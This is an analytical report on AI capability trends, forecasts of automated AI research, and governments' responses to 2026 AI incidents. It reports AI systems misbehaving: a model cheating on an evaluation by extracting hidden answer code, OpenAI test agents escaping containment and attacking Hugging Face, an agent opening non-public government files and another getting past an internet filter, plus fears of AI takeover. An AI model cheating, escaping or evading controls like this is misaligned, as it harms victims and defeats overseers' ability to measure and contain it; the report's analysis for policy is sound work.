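| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196.5 days (about 7 months) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since late 2024 (later reading) | 4.2 months | 7 times |
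| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The estimated doubling time depends on both the start date and the tasks chosen. On METR's older task suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 89. The January fit used only 11 record-setting models, and in March METR corrected an error that had affected its measurements. About four months is therefore a safer estimate of the recent doubling time than 89 days.

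The time horizon of any single model is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of about two doublings, or six to nine months of progress at recent rates.

None of these fits can show when growth will end. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data better than a straight-line increase, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But in its early stages, growth that will eventually level off can look like steady doubling.

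### When the tasks became too easy

METR has warned since May 2026 that it cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. The suite has few tasks that the strongest models fail, and METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 longest tasks, relying on estimates for the rest.

Cheating by AI models has made their capabilities harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the model's attempts to cheat were treated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

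*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for instance, its staff found none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems that a computer can mark, such as coding and mathematics, but this is harder for choices such as which research question to pursue.

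AI companies have begun to publish data on how well AI does real work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

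In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on four-hour tasks in METR's tests. For the strongest current models, he estimates that benchmarks give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's real tasks do.

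That gap amounts to only five doublings. If both measures doubled every four months, the measure of real work would be 20 months behind the other measure. Naam's more important claim is that the two are growing at different rates. He finds that OpenAI's 80% task length rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. That period is short, and OpenAI warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If they chose harder ones, the figures understate progress.

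### Forecasts with dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "automated coder" will exist, which it defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

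The group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power an automated coder would need, so its forecast is not independent evidence that the METR trend will continue.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says it is making "strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is a company target rather than a forecast, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to sound confident. In a September 2026 paper on automated research, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

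The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition of AGI used is demanding, as AI would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
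| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Personal median |
| Hinton, Bengio and others | Research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 | Tentative extrapolation |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Personal median |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI | 2050 | Median, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

These dates conflict less than they seem to. AI could replace programmers at one company in 2028 and still be worse than good lawyers or managers decades later. But someone who expects automated research to speed up everything else would find such a long gap hard to believe. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by independent experts with the backing of many governments, considers outcomes from a plateau to rapid acceleration without choosing among them.

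### Could AI speed up its own development?

Most forecasts with shorter timelines rely on the argument that AI helps researchers build a better model, which then helps them build the next one sooner. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that he had reluctantly come to expect this process to end in full automation of AI research (*Automating AI Research*).

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than new advances get harder. Suppose each doubling of capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because researchers find the easy ideas first. If each doubling also makes research twice as fast, each one takes three quarters as long as the last. Starting from four months, the doublings take 4, 3, 2.25 months and so on, and in theory an unlimited number fit into 16 months. But if each doubling makes research only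 1.2 times as fast, they take 4, 5 and 6.25 months, so progress slows down even though AI speeds up research.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out this condition for a whole economy, in which higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. This result shows what the assumptions imply, not whether anyone could fully automate software research.

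Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that such runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time from one improvement to the next shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a model always took at least a month, the doubling times in the example above would stop shrinking at about a month. But doubling every month would still be much faster than anything METR has measured.

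### The evidence from Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether the loop has started. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed its researchers and studied results from unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible.

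METR was confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and METR found only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In informal polls, staff estimated their own productivity gain at around 12 times. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because faster work by individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

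Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI had sped up the company's research.

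Estimates of AI acceleration have risen quickly. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A later report on another model gave 1.7 times, and METR's central figure is 1.9. Part of the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

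Progress has accelerated less across the industry than at Anthropic. METR's estimate of the speedup fell to 1.4 times when it included models from every developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Their finding may not contradict METR's on training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

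Another comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) states that the strongest models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Epoch AI estimated a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam's rule of thumb equates five points with one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so these rates imply doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months. The acceleration is modest, and some of it may come from differences between the two versions of the index.

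AI is probably speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic, but the evidence so far does not show that the process sustains itself. A company could double its pace once and then stay at that pace. In a self-sustaining loop, the speed-up would keep growing without a matching increase in spending, and a year of partly redacted data is too little to tell whether that is happening. Zvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but said it was not confident about that.

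### Why harm may grow at a different rate

None of the dated forecasts above predicts how much damage AI will do. The closest measurements are of models' hacking ability. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it is unclear whether this is a new, faster trend.

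AISI also tested models in simulated company networks, with each test starting after an intruder had gained access. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. These results measure what the models can do under test conditions, not how many real attacks will happen or how many will succeed.

Limiting access to a model can delay harm. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered models that the company had finished training but not released, so outside criminals could not sign up to use them. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't take them back. Harm could therefore rise sharply when a strong model becomes freely available, even if the best models have barely improved.

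Most damaging attacks need someone who wants to carry them out, but that requirement is not a complete safeguard. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models reached real systems during the companies' own tests in 2026.

Defences can improve along with the models, because a tool that finds a weakness can also help defenders fix it. But organizations are often slow to install fixes, as WannaCry's victims were, and faster attacks leave them less time to do so.

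Deployment can grow faster than capability. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October. If the chance of an accident per agent stayed the same, that growth would increase the number of accidents by 62%, even if the models did not improve.

Harm can also increase suddenly while capability improves smoothly. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds about 52% of the time. Defenders can also benefit when an attack needs all 32 steps, because they can stop it by reliably blocking one.

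## What have governments agreed since the AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By late November, governments had announced a US–China channel for AI incidents, signed a declaration in Paris and proposed new treaties, but no state was known to have accepted a new international obligation. A single government and the AI companies set the firmest limits on AI, which they could do without anyone else's agreement.

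### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, could hack. It meant to keep them isolated, but they escaped and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

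Other cases soon came to light. Anthropic reported that its models had reached outside organizations during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government portal for Medicare statistics. An Australian review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

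The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called the July episode "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI. The agents had left the environment meant to contain them, and hundreds had worked together against a real company.

The 2026 incidents may still not count as a crisis. They all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers, and the known damage was tiny compared with that of an oil spill or an epidemic. The closest comparison among the older cases is probably Three Mile Island, which other governments left the United States to deal with. OpenAI and Anthropic are also American, but the Australian case makes it harder to treat the problem as purely American.

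The start date is also less certain than in most of the earlier cases. Governments have cited several dangers since the summer, including hacking, biological weapons and the general pace of AI, and no single event clearly explains what they did. Counting from 13 July, the last day of the attack, is a reasonable convention, but it may attribute decisions to the attack that governments would have made anyway.

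### Announced, signed or working

None of the steps in this table places a legal duty on a state.

| Date | Step | Time since 13 July | Legal force | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2026 | UN Security Council briefing on AI | 72 days | None (a meeting) | Held |
| 25 September 2026 | US–China AI dialogue | 74 days | Not binding | Operating, first round held in September |
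| 25 September 2026 | US–China incident channel | 74 days | Not binding | Announced, no known use |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | 78 days | Voluntary, companies only | Signed |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | 119 days | Not binding | Signed, no timetable |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions | 129 days | Not binding, unwritten | Reported by one side |
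| 15 December 2026 | UN General Assembly informal meeting on AI | 155 days | None (a meeting) | Scheduled |
| May 2027 | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | About 10 months | None (a meeting) | Scheduled |

Only the Security Council could have bound every state at once, as it did 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke at its meeting on 23 September 2026, but the Council imposed no obligations there. The United States and China, which both have vetoes, took opposite positions on global rules, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

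The White House accord of 29 September is between President Trump and six technology companies, so it would create no obligations between states even if it were binding. AP reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that Trump promised to name someone to oversee it.

### The US–China channel

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but late on 25 September the White House published a list of outcomes that included a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.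 China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the same two commitments in *Urgent* (2026).

Neither the US nor China has publicly defined what counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, a category that leaves a lot of room for interpretation. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer at each end. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

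The channel would be most useful if something like the July episode happened between the United States and China. If American AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure during a test, Washington would need a quick and credible way to say it had not ordered an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has pointed out that it is unclear how either government would do this now.

The two countries were still setting up the channel in November. Bessent said that they "are establishing" it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The two governments scheduled their next dialogue for 27 November (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). There is no public report of anyone using the channel, although governments might not announce its use. The 1963 hotline opened ten and a half months after the Cuban missile crisis began. To match that, the new channel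 would have to open by the end of May 2027.

### The Paris Call

President Macron convened about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November, most of them by video. Six states signed the resulting declaration: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent took part, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The leaders of Britain and Japan also joined the talks but were not among the signatories, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

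In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. Developers are to disclose known risks and ensure they can shut a model down. Evaluators would test for malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. But the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026), and the signatories set no shared limit on acceptable risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks effective means of enforcement.

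That criticism is fair. The Financial Action Task Force also set standards without legal force, but it could put pressure on countries that ignored them. Six states, none of them home to the largest American or Chinese developers, cannot apply comparable pressure. The companies' signatures matter more for now, because OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the models that governments worry about.

### What Trump and Xi said about weapons

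Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. VOA reports that no written statement issued after the talks included this agreement.

The Chinese account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", which could apply to civilian systems as well as weapons.

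Bessent's words leave the scope of the understanding unclear. In the same interview, he also said that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). A rule on every military decision would cover a drone choosing its target, which a rule on major operations probably would not. The narrower rule would also restrict either army much less. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

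Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. He gave no details or dates, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### What single governments and companies did

The most forceful government act of the summer came in June, before the July episode. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

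The order needed no treaty because Anthropic is an American company, but it also affected users in every other country, whose governments had no say. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the restriction and how anyone could review it. An international body would presumably have asked for more evidence and taken longer to act.

The companies also acted fairly quickly. OpenAI said on 18 August, 36 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, that it had paused some of its trial-and-error training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

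By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a wider pause that covered training of its most capable models. OpenAI reported that the trigger was an agent that got past an internet filter on 20 September, which would make the lag five days at most. AP instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, so the lag could be much longer.

A company can end a pause whenever it likes, and its pause does not bind competitors. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards, which it decides for itself. Some laboratories have begun giving independent evaluators the same access as staff, according to [Re]Group Playbook, a newsletter from the United Nations Foundation. This access lets evaluators question a company's judgement about its safeguards, but they cannot overrule it.

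California and the European Union already impose binding rules on developers of the most advanced models. But the EU's AI Act is regional law and predates the incidents, so it does not end the lag between the incidents and a stronger international institution.

### Proposals for a convention or a new body

On 21 September, two days before the Security Council met, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Twenty-two leaders signed at first, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore. [Re]Group Playbook later reported that more than 30 countries supported it. The United States and China did not sign.

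The signatories want developers to test models before release and let qualified outsiders evaluate them. Governments would share reports of serious incidents. The leaders also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. This proposal is still a long way from a draft.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further on 26 September by proposing a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention usually sets general aims and leaves the details to later protocols, as the 1985 convention on the ozone layer did. He named two UN-linked bodies as models, the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. He would begin with comparable test methods and reports of incidents that cross borders, because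 he thinks countries do not trust one another enough for more.

By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had backed his proposal through Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network that wants the General Assembly to open negotiations. States would still face the difficult questions of whether to accept one another's evaluations and whether an international body could enforce anything itself.

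Other governments made separate proposals in September. Türkiye called for a UN convention, Germany for mandatory testing and incident reporting, and Britain for global principles. Britain also plans to promote AI standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

[Re]Group Playbook suggests ICAO as a better model than the IAEA, arguing that inspectors can track uranium and reactors more easily than software, which anyone can copy. An aviation-style body would write common safety standards, leave enforcement to national regulators and keep trade disputes out of the negotiation. It could also copy aviation's practice of letting people report honest mistakes without fear of punishment, which might have encouraged earlier disclosure of cases like July's. The proposal is attractive partly because it requires little of governments, but it would not stop a developer whose government did not enforce the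 standards.

### Why Washington and Beijing object

The United States objects to global authority in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, which complicates Britain's plan. This position leaves room for bilateral channels and voluntary pledges, the two kinds of agreement Washington has made.

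China says it wants global rules with the UN at the centre (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). Its foreign ministry has urged countries not to form exclusive groups, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. These positions explain why China might avoid a declaration drafted in Paris better than they explain why it stayed out of the Finnish and Norwegian call, whose supporters want to work through the UN.

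Governments split over a Russian draft resolution on AI, which a UN General Assembly committee approved on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. China, India and Brazil voted in favour (72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026)). The draft supports the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and does not cover military uses. According to Russian accounts of the debate, Western states objected mainly to its passages on sharing technology. The full Assembly will vote in December, but its resolution would only be a recommendation.

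Many developing countries have been wary of safety rules because they fear losing access to AI. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on an earlier UN agreement on digital technology, told Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches, that some delegations had suspected such rules would be a new version of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. She now sees more agreement that safety needs to be discussed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

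## Would responses at historical speed come in time for AI?

If a serious AI crisis struck in December 2026 and governments moved at the speeds of the 26 completed historical responses, just under a third of responses would be working by mid-2028, half by mid-2030 and all by 2050. Forecasts of very capable AI span the same dates, so whether responses would come in time depends mainly on which forecast is right. It also depends on when a crisis comes and whether a binding international duty is the response that matters most.

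### How much AI improves during a lag

During a lag of $L$ months, a capability that doubles every $d$ months grows by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

For example, the first aviation security audit came 14 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, the horizon would double three and a half times in 14 months, growing about 11-fold. At the 2019–2025 average of seven months per doubling, it would grow fourfold.

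| Historical lag | Length | Growth at 4 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September to resolution 1373 | 17 days | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| Chernobyl to adoption of two conventions | 5 months | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 11 September to first aviation audit | 14 months | 11 times | 4 times |
| SARS to adoption of health regulations | 26 months | 90 times | 13 times |
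| Median of all 31 cases | 51 months | 6,900 times | 156 times |

If the horizon starts at 16 hours, the most that METR's earlier tasks could measure reliably, then at the faster rate it would reach about 38 hours, roughly a working week, by the end of the Chernobyl lag. It would reach about 180 hours by the end of the aviation lag and about 1,450 hours, or eight months of full-time work, by the end of the SARS lag. At the slower rate, the three figures would be 26, 64 and 210 hours.

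The formula can also give a deadline. If governments could cope with models whose horizon was four times as long as it was on the day of the crisis, they would have two doubling times to respond. That is eight months at the faster rate or 14 months at the slower rate. Of the 26 completed responses, four came within eight months and eight came within 14.

The formula gives absurd results for long lags. MARPOL took sixteen and a half years, and in that time a 16-hour horizon that doubled every four months would grow to more than a trillion years. The trend would have ended, or the measure would have become meaningless, long before then.

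### Why 90 times the horizon is not 90 times the danger

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and most difficult tasks are harmless. Danger is more likely to rise in steps, as models gain particular harmful abilities.

Suppose an attack would take a skilled person 200 hours. Danger would then increase little as the horizon grew from 16 to 50 hours, but could increase a great deal as it grew from 150 to 200. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would reach 200 after 3.6 doublings, which take about 14.6 months at the faster rate and 25.5 months at the slower one. A response as fast as the aviation audits would come just in time at the faster rate and with almost a year to spare at the slower one. A response that took 26 months, as the new regulations did after SARS, would be almost a year late at the faster rate and about two weeks late at the slower one.

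The danger also depends on access, defences and the number of agents that companies run. For cyber tasks alone, AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months gives about eightfold growth over 14 months, but even this figure measures success in tests.

The trend may speed up or slow down. If the first doubling took four months and AI sped up its own development so that each later doubling took three quarters as long as the one before, the horizon would double seven times in 14 months, growing at least 128-fold. If each doubling instead took a quarter longer than the one before, the horizon would grow only about sevenfold in that time.

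In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably cause a much larger acceleration, with a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a 14-month lag would cover almost 12 years of ordinary progress, and the median lag more than 42 years. They illustrate the problem by compressing the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours, which leaves President Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. But their argument concerns the period after AI can do most research, so it doesn't show that progress will be this fast in the next 14 months.

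### Which responses would beat the forecasts

Most of the dates in the next table come from forecasts of AI capability, but one concerns harm. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but he gave no probability.

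The table assumes a shock in December 2026 and counts responses by how long they took to enter into force, or to be first used where a body already had the power.

| Date | What someone expects, fears or aims for | Time after the shock | Completed responses in time | Slowest one in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Destructive botnet (Amodei, latest date) | 9 months | 4 of 26 | US–Soviet hotline |
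| March 2028 | Automated AI researcher (OpenAI's target) | 15 months | 8 of 26 | Aviation security audits |
| Mid-2028 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | 18 months | 8 of 26 | Aviation security audits |
| Mid-2030 | Automated coder (Lifland) | 3 years 6 months | 13 of 26 | Ship and port security code |
| 2050 | AGI (Forecasting Research Institute panel) | At least 23 years | 26 of 26 | Ship safety convention after the Titanic |

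Adding the five unresolved cases lowers the share of responses that would come in time to about a quarter by mid-2028 and two fifths by mid-2030. A response as slow as one of these cases would not come even by 2050, because states still have not agreed on inspections for biological weapons more than 47 years after the Sverdlovsk leak.

Responses look faster if they are counted when governments adopt them, before they take effect. About half of the measures that governments adopted would have an agreed text by March 2028. But an agreed text can have little effect for a long time. At its historical speed, the ban on shooting at airliners would be adopted in August 2027 and take effect in January 2042.

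The choice of forecast matters more than either of these choices. Replacing Kokotajlo's date with the expert panel's raises the count from 8 to all 26. Even if the panel's date is right, governments may need to act before 2050, because AI could cause serious harm long before it outperforms most professionals.

### How far the old cases resemble AI

Existing organizations produced six of the eight responses that would arrive by mid-2028. The other two were the hotline, which needed the consent of only two governments, and the partial test ban, which needed three. AI has no international body with comparable powers, so a crisis in December 2026 could get a similarly fast response only from the Security Council or a very small group of governments. Either would need the United States and China to agree.

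Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI policy from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses across the economy, that private companies develop much of it and that inspectors can't easily detect software. Hatz replies that comparing different technologies can still supply useful concepts and warnings, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

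That is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't help much with predicting a lag. To predict one for AI from a nuclear case, the two need to be alike in how many governments must agree, what each must give up and whether they can check on one another. Rules limiting the strongest AI models would be much harder on all three counts than the Chernobyl conventions were. Hatz also reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

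Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, adds that private firms decide what to build, how quickly and when to release it. He contrasts the swift ozone protocol with climate change, where action is still difficult despite fairly clear scientific agreement. He thinks AI moves fast and lacks such agreement. Responses to AI may therefore be slower than past responses. But the leading developers are in very few countries, which would make a deal easier if those countries wanted one.

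### Whether a crisis comes early enough

The plan to strengthen an international institution after crises depends on a crisis serious enough to make governments act but mild enough for them to recover from. The Hugging Face attack was survivable, but Amodei notes that it was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The attack has produced no new obligation so far.

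Waiting for a bigger shock uses up time. If the shock came in December 2027 instead, only three of the 26 responses would be working by mid-2028 and 11 by mid-2030. MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss dangers that would leave nobody able to respond, such as a takeover by AI or by a small group controlling it. A rule that governments write only after such an event would be useless.

Governments had more room for error with older hazards because those hazards grew slowly. The oil tankers Torrey Canyon and Amoco Cadiz were wrecked eleven years apart, and MARPOL came very late but still dealt with much the same problem. By the time an AI rule written after one incident took effect, far stronger models could be in use, and the rule's tests and thresholds might already be out of date.

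Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions "requires crisis", citing the League of Nations, the United Nations and the IAEA. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that institutions usually learn by trial and error, which would be too slow during very rapid progress. If both are right, governments would act only after a crisis, and by then they would have too little time. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports a related warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. The panel said governments need evidence to make good policy but may not get it until it is too late.

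A series of smaller incidents might build support for stronger institutions without a disaster, but the record gives only limited grounds for hope. States often recognized a weakness years before a large shock and did not fix it. The ozone protocol is the best counterexample, since governments had set a date for adopting it before they knew about the ozone hole.

### Do the duties have to bind states?

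Companies can act much faster than states can negotiate treaties. OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training 36 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, about as quickly as the Security Council acted on Syria. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument for relying partly on company action. He wrote that passing laws takes time, so companies should set common standards while legislators work. He also proposed basing outside evaluators permanently inside each company to check that it keeps its promises.

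In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that fully understanding AI risks could easily take decades, so companies should publish imperfect commitments early and keep revising them, much as they release and improve their products. This suits a fast-moving technology better than waiting for a complete set of rules. But if commitments are easy to revise, companies can also weaken them, particularly when a competitor is catching up.

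National law is a stronger substitute. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, told a UN summit in July 2026 that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current climate. Stokel-Walker reports that Lamanauskas saw two alternatives, which were national rules that apply worldwide in practice and company policies that cover users everywhere. The US order that led Anthropic to switch off two models showed how far one government's influence can extend.

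International duties matter less for problems that the United States or China could solve by regulating its own developers than for problems where each country holds back from regulating because it expects the other to race ahead. Companies' voluntary promises are also weakest in the second case, so they can serve as a stopgap for some months better than they can replace an agreement between governments.

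### Could diplomacy go faster?

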